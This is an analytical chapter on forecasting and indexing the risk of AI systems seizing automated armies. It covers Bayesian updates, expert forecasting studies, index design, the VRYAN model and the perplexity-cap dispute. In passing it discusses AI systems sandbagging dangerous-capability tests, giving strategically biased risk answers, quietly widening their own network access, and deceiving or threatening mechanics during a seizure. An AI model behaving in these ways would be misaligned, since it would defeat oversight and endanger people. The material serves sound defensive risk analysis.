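Most models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. Accounting for the links between inputs quickly becomes unmanageable as inputs are added, because five inputs form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The short sum for one army already has eight inputs an analyst can set freely (the third capability belief follows from the other two), and these form 28 pairs. Jackson and colleagues report doubts raised at the workshop about whether complex models are worth building from sparse data, since such models can look precise while depending on guesses.

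A single hidden error can matter more than all the other inputs. AI systems may do badly on dangerous tests because the testers didn't try hard enough, or because the system deliberately underperforms. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would dominate everything else in their models. Suppose test results support the beliefs 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, but there is a 0.2 chance that the tests were misleading and that 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 would be right. For the heavily automated army, the risk becomes

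0.8 × 0.32% + 0.2 × 2.5% ≈ 0.76%,

more than twice what the test results alone imply. Two thirds of it comes from the one-in-five chance that the tests were wrong.

The models also describe one attack against a fixed defence, while real defenders adapt. They cover only the scenarios somebody thought of, which is why Jackson and colleagues suggest that many of these models give a lower bound on risk. A lower bound cannot show that an army is safe, though it may be enough for deciding which safeguard to buy first.

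Another problem with simulated experts in this field is that language models would be judging the risk from language models. Jackson and colleagues describe this circularity and worry that more capable systems might give strategically biased answers. Someone estimating the chance that a misaligned AI seizes an army should not rely on figures from an AI that may itself be misaligned.

Their most practical advice is to build several models with different assumptions. If one model gives a risk of 0.3 percent and another gives 3 percent, but in both, separating drone networks reduces the risk more than keeping repair crews, a defence ministry can act on that agreement. The tenfold gap then shows which assumptions need more work. They also recommend recording the evidence behind every input and revising a model when that evidence changes, rather than on a fixed schedule.

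### Updating on one piece of news

Rebuilding a whole model for every news story would be tedious. A quicker method starts from an existing estimate and asks how much more likely the news would be if a takeover were coming than if it were not. That comparison is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 1 percent probability is odds of 1 to 99.

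Suppose an analyst puts the chance of takeover this decade at 1 percent and then learns that a major force no longer requires human approval for drone strikes. The analyst thinks this news had a 60 percent chance of appearing in a decade that ends in takeover and a 20 percent chance in one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 60 / 20 = 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by 3 gives odds of 3:99, which is a probability of about 2.9 percent.

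If everyone had expected the change, the figures might be 0.9 and 0.8. The ratio would then be 1.125, and the estimate would rise only to 1.1 percent. The absence of a change is also evidence. With the original figures, a decade in which the force kept human approval would have a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the estimate would fall to 0.5 percent. An analyst who raises the estimate after worrying news but never lowers it after quiet years is making a mistake.

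There is also a limit on how far any news can move an estimate. The analyst's figures imply that the overall probability of the news was about 0.204. Even if such news came before every takeover, the estimate could rise no higher than 0.01 / 0.204, or 4.9 percent, without contradicting what the analyst believed before.

The easiest error is to count related news twice. If the same army then connects its drones to one network, both changes may come from one modernization plan, and multiplying by 3 again, which would take the estimate to 8.3 percent, could overstate the risk. The second multiplier should be how much more likely the second change is in a decade with a takeover than in one without, given that the first change has already happened. That ratio could be close to 1. For the same reason, an analyst who has multiplied by 3 should not also raise the army's control score in the full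 sum and apply the higher success figure.

### Conditional trees

A likelihood ratio is only as good as the judgment behind it, and an analyst can ask people who have studied the subject which facts would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of short-term prediction. The interviews concerned human extinction from AI, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, which is a much narrower outcome than takeover.

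In each interview of about an hour, the participant estimated the chance of extinction and then named events that would greatly change the estimate. A team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with exact conditions for a yes or no. Eight superforecasters screened the questions, spending about a minute on each, and the researchers selected a short list for closer study, at about 20 minutes a question. Eleven experts each answered a few questions from the short list.

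McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which combines how likely an event is with how much it would change the forecaster's estimate. They report it as a percentage of the maximum, where 100 percent means the answer would remove all uncertainty about extinction. The table shows some averages for the superforecasters.

| Event | Chance of happening | Risk of extinction if it happens, compared with before | Share of uncertainty removed |
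|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the world responds poorly | 6% | 23 times | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 times | 3.55% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 times | 1.59% |
| By 2030, AI becomes involved in nuclear weapons control, or a leading worry of nuclear experts | 18% | 1.5 times | 0.68% |
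| By 2030, an AI arms race with no clear winner | 39% | 1.0 times | 0.26% |

The questions for 2030 that came out of the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Asking experts what would change their minds seems to work better than using questions the public finds interesting. But the samples were tiny, and one person could determine a ranking. For example, one superforecaster gave only a 0.5 percent chance to the loss of access to banks and other services, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Differences between individual questions were not statistically significant.

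The nuclear question is the closest to a military indicator, and it only slightly changed the estimates of the seven people who answered it. The arms race question barely changed the superforecasters' estimates and changed the experts' by a factor of 1.1, but it covered AI spending, research collaboration and the balance between rivals, not the automation of armies. None of the 15 questions in the main ranking covered machines taking over weapons production, repair or supply, so the study can't show whether the five measures would change anyone's estimate.

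The results are still useful for checking the invented news about drone strikes. By the same formula, a likelihood ratio of 3 with those chances would remove about 6.7 percent of the uncertainty. That is slightly more than the superforecasters' top question, which was whether AI would kill over a million people, so an analyst who proposes a ratio of 3 for a change in military rules should have a good argument for it. An increase of half, as with the nuclear question, would raise an estimate of 1 percent to 1.5 percent.

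Seven of the superforecasters also considered the first three events in the table together with a fourth, a finding by experts that extinction-level pathogens would soon be feasible. Multiplying the separate effects of the four events would raise the risk about 1,400-fold, from the group's original average of 0.25 percent to an impossible 350 percent. When the forecasters considered all four events happening together, their estimate of the risk rose 10.7-fold. Part of the gap arises because one or two people pulled up the separate averages, but it also shows how treating overlapping evidence as independent can inflate an estimate.

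In August 2024 the institute opened a public series on the forecasting site Metaculus. It includes the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and forecasts of extinction conditional on each. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the original participants again after 2030, when the first answers are known, to see whether they change their estimates as they said they would.

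An analyst could run a smaller version for armies. Participants would estimate the chance of takeover and name the military facts that would most change their estimate. They would then forecast those facts and give their revised estimate for each outcome. If logistics officers and AI researchers both named a repair depot that runs without staff, that would be a far better reason to track sustainment than its place on a list of five.

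### When experts disagree 160-fold

Longer discussion doesn't necessarily bring experts closer to agreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find the near-term questions that divided them. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other.

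Averaging the two groups' estimates hides their disagreement. The ordinary average of 20 and 0.12 percent is about 10 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds, another common method, gives 1.7 percent. Neither figure represents what anybody in the study thought, and the choice between two respectable formulas changes the answer sixfold. Reporting both groups' figures is more informative.

The groups would also respond to different evidence. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the questions most informative to the worried group tended to be about alignment research. The sceptics found theoretical arguments unpersuasive, but would change their minds if they saw lethal technologies or AI systems doing real harm. A rise in military automation might therefore change one group's estimate but not the other's.

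*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests taking another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This helps people find out which input they disagree about. The two analysts who estimated the risk for the heavily automated army at 0.32 and 2.5 percent would find that they agreed on every probability of attempt and success, and disagreed only about how capable AI will become.

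Agreement between experts can be misleading too, because people who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), a panel of 20 is worth

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent experts. A panel of 100 is worth 1.98, and no panel could ever be worth more than two. Adding a historian of coups or a supply officer, who would probably make different mistakes, might improve the estimate more than adding ten more AI researchers.

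### Calibration without past takeovers

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can check this within months, but nobody can check it for AI takeover because no takeover has happened. For the same reason, nobody could fit an index's weights to takeovers the way researchers fitted weights to the outcomes of wars.

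Waiting to see whether a takeover happens is a slow way to test a probability estimate. If one forecaster gives takeover a 1 percent chance per decade and another gives it 5 percent, a decade without a takeover favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 0.99 / 0.95, or 1.04. Experiments are also difficult. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect evidence about such risks typically requires building powerful AI, which would increase the danger if it is real.

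A good record on other questions is only partly reassuring. Most research on forecasting covers periods of up to two years, as McCaslin and colleagues note, and there is little evidence that people can accurately forecast one event assuming another happens. Their own forecasters' first answers often broke the limit on how far news can move an estimate. Software flagged many of these errors and prompted revisions, which made the forecasts more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

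Much of what goes into an estimate can still be checked, starting with the indicators. For example, a forecaster might give a 0.7 chance that Force A's sustainment score will reach 0.3 by the end of 2028. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. If Force A reaches 0.3 in time, the forecaster's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for always answering 0.5. After 50 such questions, it would be fairly clear which forecasters understand military automation.

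Links between indicators can be checked in the same way. If experts say that an army that drops human approval has a 0.8 chance of joining its drone networks within two years, several armies may eventually provide a test of that figure. Single conditions on a route can also be checked. For example, a navy can invite specialists to try to break into a network and compare their success with the figure in the model. Murray and colleagues plan to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers, then compare the predictions with the results.

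For the takeover probability itself, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters predict one another's judgments. Forecasters can then be scored within weeks instead of decades, and they are rewarded for working out what other careful forecasters would conclude. But this could also reward a shared mistake. If everyone on a panel underestimates how easily an AI could hire mechanics, the member who best predicts that error gets the best score.

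Accurate forecasts of the indicators don't solve the hardest problem either, because someone may predict exactly when armies will automate repair and still have no idea how this changes the chance of takeover. The trick that Murray and colleagues played on their reviewer could at least show whether experts have firm views about that link. An analyst could change a 0.2 in the success grid to 0.02, write a plausible reason, and send it out for review. If nobody notices, the original 0.2 wasn't very informative. If the reviewers object, they may know something about the subject, or they may only share the same assumptions.

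## Deciding whether to publish a single index

Some ministers and journalists will want one number, even after an analyst has scored five measures, found a bottleneck for each route and estimated a range of probabilities. Whether a single number makes sense depends on how the parts of an index relate to what it measures.

### Two kinds of index

Statisticians call measures reflective when they all reflect one underlying quantity. For example, if a room contains five thermometers, its temperature causes all five readings, so they should nearly agree, and averaging them cancels some of the error. If two read far below the other three, they are probably broken and can be ignored. Removing one thermometer doesn't change what the rest measure.

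By contrast, rent, food and transport are formative measures of a household's cost of living, meaning that together they make it up rather than being symptoms of it. Rent can rise while food gets cheaper without either figure being wrong, and a total that left out rent would measure something else.

We can tell the two kinds apart by imagining a change to one part alone. Holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room, whereas raising the rent raises the cost of living.

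### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is reflective, meaning that it assumes one underlying ability explains most of an AI model's results on many different benchmarks. It is calculated with item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who took different exams. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale and can score a model that has been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

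In its usual form, the theory predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 1, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 2. A model with a capability of 1 should score 0.73 on the easy benchmark and 0.27 on the hard one. If a second model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 0.5, its capability must be 2, and it should score 0.88 on the easy one.

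A single index, C, works only if results on different benchmarks rise and fall together. If the best models at mathematics were often the worst at programming, no single value of C could predict a model's scores on both. High correlation between benchmarks is therefore good evidence for using one scale.

The scale is useful for following a trend, because individual benchmarks stop being informative once every new model passes them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming in April 2024. Epoch AI also publishes a range for each score, such as about 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.

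A good general scale can still mislead about a particular job. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the ECI. But when Epoch AI graded both by hand on tasks from its own work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). One organization's tasks are a narrow sample, and another employer might find a smaller gap. Still, the task results would have been more useful than the ECI scores to anyone choosing a model for research.

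### Which kind the five measures are

If the aim is to estimate takeover risk, the five measures of military automation are formative, meaning that each one measures something that contributes to the risk. For example, if an army automated its repair depots and changed nothing else, the risk would rise because an AI that seized its weapons could keep them working for longer.

The scores might still be correlated, because an arms race or better AI could raise all five. An analyst could then use them to build a reflective index of how far the technology has spread through an army. That spread is reasonable to measure, but it isn't takeover risk, and treating it as takeover risk would lead to a serious mistake about Force A.

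Force A's scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The two low scores are for production and sustainment, and in a long war they are the main thing protecting Force A's government. Taking the median would treat the five scores like thermometer readings of the same temperature, where two low values would look like faults. Force A's median is 0.7 and Force B's is 0.5, so Force A would seem clearly more dangerous.

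Correlation between the five measures is therefore a poor reason to add them up. The analyst needs a theory of how the functions work together, such as one that sets out the conditions each route to takeover requires.

### The case for one number

There are three good arguments for publishing an index anyway. The first is that it shows a trend. Many more people could follow one line on a chart than five scores for 40 armies over ten years.

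An index can also attract public attention, which is the purpose of the *AI Safety Clock* run by IMD, a business school. The clock is modelled on the Doomsday Clock, which warns of nuclear war. Midnight stands for the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning highly capable AI that operates without human oversight, could do significant harm. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. A year later, IMD (2025) moved it from 24 to 20 minutes, its largest single change, citing the spread of AI agents and the use of AI in weapons. It has stood at 18 minutes since IMD (2026) moved it again in March.

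IMD's clock depends on three factors: how well AI reasons (sophistication), how well it works without human input (autonomy), and what it can do in the physical world, including with weapons (execution). IMD looks at technology and regulation for each factor, and good regulation can move the clock back. Its sources are expert opinion and a dashboard that tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds.

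IMD gives no formula for combining the factors. Its explanation of execution suggests that they should be multiplied, because it says even a sophisticated and autonomous AI poses limited risk if it cannot act on the world. But nobody outside IMD can check whether the clock follows this rule, or how much regulation would offset a new kind of weapon.

A minute on the clock has no fixed meaning either. The clock moved nine minutes in its first year, a pace that would have brought it to midnight around the end of 2027. It then moved two minutes in six months, a pace that would bring it to midnight in the autumn of 2030. Neither date is a forecast, since IMD doesn't claim to predict anything, but a clock is likely to make readers think about how much time is left. The clock is a way of publicizing IMD's judgment, and people who trust that judgment can use it that way, but it would be a poor basis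 for deciding which army to worry about.

The third argument is that one number can serve as a fixed trigger. Governments could agree in advance that inspectors will visit an army's command networks if its index passes 0.6. Without such a rule, ministers who dislike the inspection could point to whichever of the five measures had improved. An agreed trigger is harder to dispute, and this may be the best reason to have an index.

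### The case against

*Mashup Indices of Development* (Martin Ravallion, World Bank, 2010) is the best-known critique of indices of this kind. A "mashup" index is one whose makers choose the components and weights largely as they please, because neither theory nor established practice settles the choice. Gross domestic product also combines very different things, but it uses market prices as weights. A takeover index has no market prices to use and no past takeovers to learn from, so it would be a mashup by this definition.

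Ravallion's main complaint is that the trade-offs in mashup indices are hidden. The ranking is easy to read, but the rate at which a gain in one component offsets a loss in another may appear only in an appendix, if at all. In later work on the Human Development Index, Ravallion found that a new formula had sharply reduced the index's implicit value for an extra year of life in poor countries compared with rich ones, and most users had probably not noticed. The new formula was a geometric mean, which an analyst might also use to score armies. With equal weights, a small rise in sustainment would count eight times as much as the same rise in autonomy for Force A, but the two would count equally for Force B.

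The index's publishers could print, beside the score, the rates at which it trades the five component scores off against each other. This would answer the objection that the rates are hidden, but readers would find the index and its rates harder to interpret than the five scores alone.

Andrew Marshall raised a more basic difficulty in a 1966 RAND paper, *Problems of Estimating Military Power*. Analysts usually compared forces by listing their men and equipment side by side. Marshall objected that such lists don't show what one force could do against another in a particular place and situation. A division that could hold a mountain pass might be useless on an island, so it would need a different score for each.

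The point applies even more strongly to takeover. Force A is more dangerous than Force B in a seizure that lasts hours and probably less dangerous in a war that lasts years. No single weighting fixes this, because the two situations require different rankings. A defender of the index could publish a separate one for each situation, which seems a good idea but means giving up the single index.

Another objection is that a single index would be falsely precise. Given the earlier ranges for its secret production and sustainment scores, Force A's average could be from 0.47 to 0.62. Ranking it at 0.50, just above another army at 0.49, would imply a difference that nobody had observed. This fault is the easiest to correct. Index makers can publish ranges, as Epoch AI does, and put armies into broad groups instead of ranking them.

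Gaming the index is harder to prevent. Suppose a treaty caps the plain average at 0.55. Force A, at 0.50, wants to connect all its weapons to one network, which would raise its integration score from 0.7 to 1.0 and its average to 0.56. If it also returns a tenth of the work in its munitions factories to people, its average falls to 0.54. Force A would then comply with the treaty but be more dangerous than before, because its average on the three measures that matter for a quick seizure would have risen from 0.73 to 0.83.

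An average is unusually easy to game, because an army can offset a dangerous change with a harmless one. The usual reply, that governments can game any rule, is true, but a separate limit on integration would at least have forced Force A to break the rule or hide the connection.

### VRYAN, a computer model that was supposed to warn of war

The Soviet Union tried something similar during the Cold War, using a single number with a threshold to warn of nuclear attack. The fullest account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret study by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified part of it in 2015.

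According to the board, the KGB developed a computer model called VRYAN in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be tempted to strike first if it gained decisive superiority, so a measure of relative strength would warn of an attack. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance of strength without such a model.

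The model contained 40,000 weighted elements. The board did not know what the elements were, but reported that they came from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves.

The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

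| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

Some in the KGB had expected technical progress to improve the score, but it fell. Reports based on the model are said to have gone to the Politburo once a month. If the score dropped below 40, the KGB and military leaders would tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored sentence, the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of that drop, though the missing words may have made this less definite.

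The board did not know how far the model influenced the Politburo. It found no link between the model and military plans, and no evidence of contingency plans based on the score. But it suspected that a model presented as scientific would have appealed to Soviet leaders, because almost all of them had trained as engineers. An article in files published by the National Security Archive, a research institute, refers to a Soviet method that had "cataloged and computerized" the balance of power and whose results were supposed to be "highly objective".

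Historians dispute much of this, and their argument centres on Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The board concluded that Soviet fear of an American attack was genuine and that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger". History News Network quotes several writers who agree, including Steve Blank, who blamed computer models for bringing the superpowers close to accidental war. Other documents published by the National Security Archive suggest that some Soviet leaders were only posturing for political gain.

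*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) uses East German, Czechoslovak and other archives to argue that the system, which Miles calls RYaN, was still a research project in 1983. Officials were arguing about which warning signs to include and how to balance them. The candidates included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, the evacuation of museums and the mass slaughter of livestock. The final list of 292 signs was not ready until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm told East German colleagues that the fundamental decisions had not yet been made. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered the whole project a waste of time.

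Miles also finds that the claim that war nearly broke out rests largely on one KGB defector, Oleg Gordievsky, and that scholars who use Eastern archives tend to be the most sceptical of it. This is strong evidence that nobody in Moscow was ready to start a war because of a list of warning signs. It is less decisive about the monthly score, because the KGB's archives remain mostly closed and the two accounts may partly concern different things with the same name. *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a CIA study by Fischer, also mentions a KGB computer program that was already several years old when analysts used it for an assessment in early 1981.

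Even if the score never influenced a decision, its design shows the risk of attaching a trigger to an index. The weights came from a war fought mostly without nuclear weapons. Nobody has published a reason for setting the threshold at 40 rather than 35 or 50. With the score at 45, an error of one ninth in the estimate of Soviet power would have been enough to cross that threshold. Because the score was relative, American growth of 12.5 percent would have lowered it from 45 to 40 without any change in the Soviet Union or in American intentions.

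The trigger was also tied to the worst possible response. If a takeover index wrongly passes 0.6 and inspectors visit a command network, the inspectors waste a week. If the agreed response is to bomb a rival's automated factories, a mistake in the index's weights could start a war. A trigger based on an uncertain number should lead to a response that governments can reverse.

### The dispute over perplexity

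In late 2026, AI companies began arguing about a trigger of their own. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

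*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private computer code, which the company keeps out of training, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 by the time models were starting to solve open mathematics problems. If the loss uses the natural logarithm, as is usual, the model's uncertainty fell from that of a choice between 2.7 equally likely fragments of code to that of a choice between 2.1. Under chief scientist Pachocki's plan, companies would agree on limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

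Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own loss curve, and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, but he saw three problems with using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good answers. A company can also change the figure by adjusting how it trains or tests a model. And a cap on pretraining would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

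Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, given in oaoage's Japanese summary *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show the first problem. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which is not directly comparable with the public one, according to *Epoch AI*, another page of the online notes.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
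| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are more than 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but is 12 points behind o3. A limit at 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated how much a cap would slow progress. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. That could help a lot, but models would keep improving after they reached the cap.

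Some people defend perplexity as one measure among several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate and quotes a member of the evaluation group METR who thinks it is much better than measuring computing power, because a lot of progress comes from using computers more efficiently. Kaplan's alternative is also a set of measures: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

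Armies would face the same difficulties. A cap on unapproved strikes could push commanders to approve strikes that nobody has time to think about, just as a cap on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. If each army defined "autonomous" for itself, outsiders could likewise compare trends but not levels. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's proposals name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who would work inside the companies. An arms agreement would need something similar, but armies are much more secretive than companies.

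### What to publish instead

There are at least four alternatives to a single index. The table shows what each would report for Force A, using invented figures.

| Form | Report for Force A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Profile of five scores | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | Readers have to judge what the pattern means |
| Threshold on each measure | Over the line for a quick seizure, under it for a long war | Small changes near a line look important |
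| Named bottleneck for each route | Sustainment in a long war; none stands out in a quick seizure | Doesn't show how dangerous the force is |
| Probability range at a stated capability | 4 to 20 percent if an attempt is made | Depends heavily on expert judgment |

Publishing a profile is the most honest of the four options because it involves the fewest choices, and other analysts can apply their own weights to it. It may not help a minister much, because someone with no view on how to weight drones against mechanics will probably average the five numbers in their head, which recreates the index without documenting how it was made.

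Thresholds can require several conditions to hold at once. Suppose the alarm for a quick seizure goes off when autonomy, control released and integration are all at least 0.6, and the alarm for a long war goes off when all five measures are at least 0.4. Force A sets off only the first alarm and Force B only the second. An army cannot turn off an alarm by improving an unrelated measure, as it could if the alarm used an average, but it can avoid the first alarm by holding one of the three scores at 0.59. The thresholds also need a justification, which VRYAN's threshold of 40 lacked.

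Some thresholds are prohibitions rather than alarms. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, in which certain risks are intolerable whatever the benefits. A rule that no AI may have authority to launch nuclear weapons belongs to this tradition and doesn't need a score.

A named bottleneck is the most useful thing to publish for deciding what to protect, because it gives a defence ministry something specific to do, such as keeping enough mechanics who can refuse to work. But two armies can have the same bottleneck and very different levels of danger, so publishing the bottleneck alone isn't enough.

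The range of probabilities for Force A comes from the earlier estimates for taking the existing arsenal, assuming AI that matches skilled people at all computer work. The low end, 4 percent, applies if Force A's machines can only recharge small drones and its mechanics refuse to help. If the mechanics keep working because the AI has deceived or threatened them, and the force therefore lasts as well as one whose machines can repair launchers, the probability is 20 percent. The range is wide, but readers can see that it depends on whether the mechanics keep working.

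The 1990 study of the war scare suggests also reporting each major explanation for a change in the indicators, with two weights: how likely it is and how much harm would come from wrongly rejecting it. In that study, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticized American analysts for settling on a single confident explanation of Soviet behaviour and wanted them to weigh the major explanations in this way. Suppose Force A's integration score jumps, with a 0.9 chance that this is ordinary modernization and a 0.1 chance that a misaligned AI has been arranging wider access for itself. If wrongly rejecting the first explanation does 1 unit of harm and wrongly rejecting the second does 50, the expected harms are 0.9 and 5, so the less likely explanation deserves the investigation.

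On balance, a single index is defensible for tracking the automation of one army over time, if its definitions stay fixed and the five scores appear beside it. "Index of automation" would be a more accurate name than "index of takeover risk". For comparing the danger from different armies, a profile that identifies the bottleneck and gives a range of probabilities is better, because it doesn't require ranking a quick seizure and a long war on one scale.

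### A one-page report for Force A

Jackson and colleagues describe an AI risk assessment method, developed by Wisakanto and others, that gives risk levels in bands, records the assumptions behind them and collects the results on a "report card". The page below does something similar for Force A. All of it is invented except the figures on coding speed.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | By the end of 2035, AI systems have controlled Force A for a year, without anyone directing them to and against the will of its government |
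| Assumed capability | AI matches skilled people at all work done from a computer |
| AI today | Speeds up coding 1.04 to 4 times (August 2026), compared with about 20 times for full automation; no comparable test for attacks on military networks |
| Autonomy | 0.8 of engagements; the force has between 0.3 and 1.1 times the drones needed to defeat its own crewed units |
| Control released | 0.7; time spent on each approval unknown |
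| Production | 0.2 (range 0.1 to 0.5) |
| Sustainment | 0.1 (range 0.05 to 0.4) |
| Integration | 0.7; one headquarters can command a decisive share |
| Bottleneck in a quick seizure | None stands out |
| Bottleneck in a long war | Sustainment |
| Chance that an attempt to take the arsenal succeeds | 4 percent if mechanics refuse to help, 20 percent if they keep working |
| Main assumption | Resistance ends within 30 days and does not return |
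| Would raise the estimate | A repair depot runs for a week without staff |
| Would lower the estimate | The force splits its drones between separate networks |
| Not estimated | The chance of an attempt; the other two routes |

The page has no overall score. A minister who reads only the row on success can still see that the mechanics matter and ask how the army would make sure the mechanics knew who was giving the orders. A critic can dispute any row without rejecting the whole page. For example, someone who thinks resistance would last for years should put the chance of success below both figures.

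### Faults a reviewer should look for

A reviewer can check an index or a report of this kind for the following faults:

- The event is vague. Two people given the same story of the future could disagree about whether a takeover had happened.
- A score appears as a probability, or a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as a 20 percent increase in danger.
- The level of AI capability is missing, or has no evidence or date attached.
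- The weights have no exchange rates in words, and nobody has tried other weights.
- The combining rule lets a high score make up for something an AI could not do without.
- The same evidence counts twice, for example when one log of drone strikes supports two scores.
- The end points or definitions changed between years, so part of the trend comes from the method.
- Secret data have been replaced by an average, or have received a low weight because they are secret.
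- A threshold has no derivation, or leads to an action that governments could not undo.
- An army could improve its score without becoming safer. The reviewer should spend an hour trying to find a way.
- Nothing is listed that would lower the estimate.
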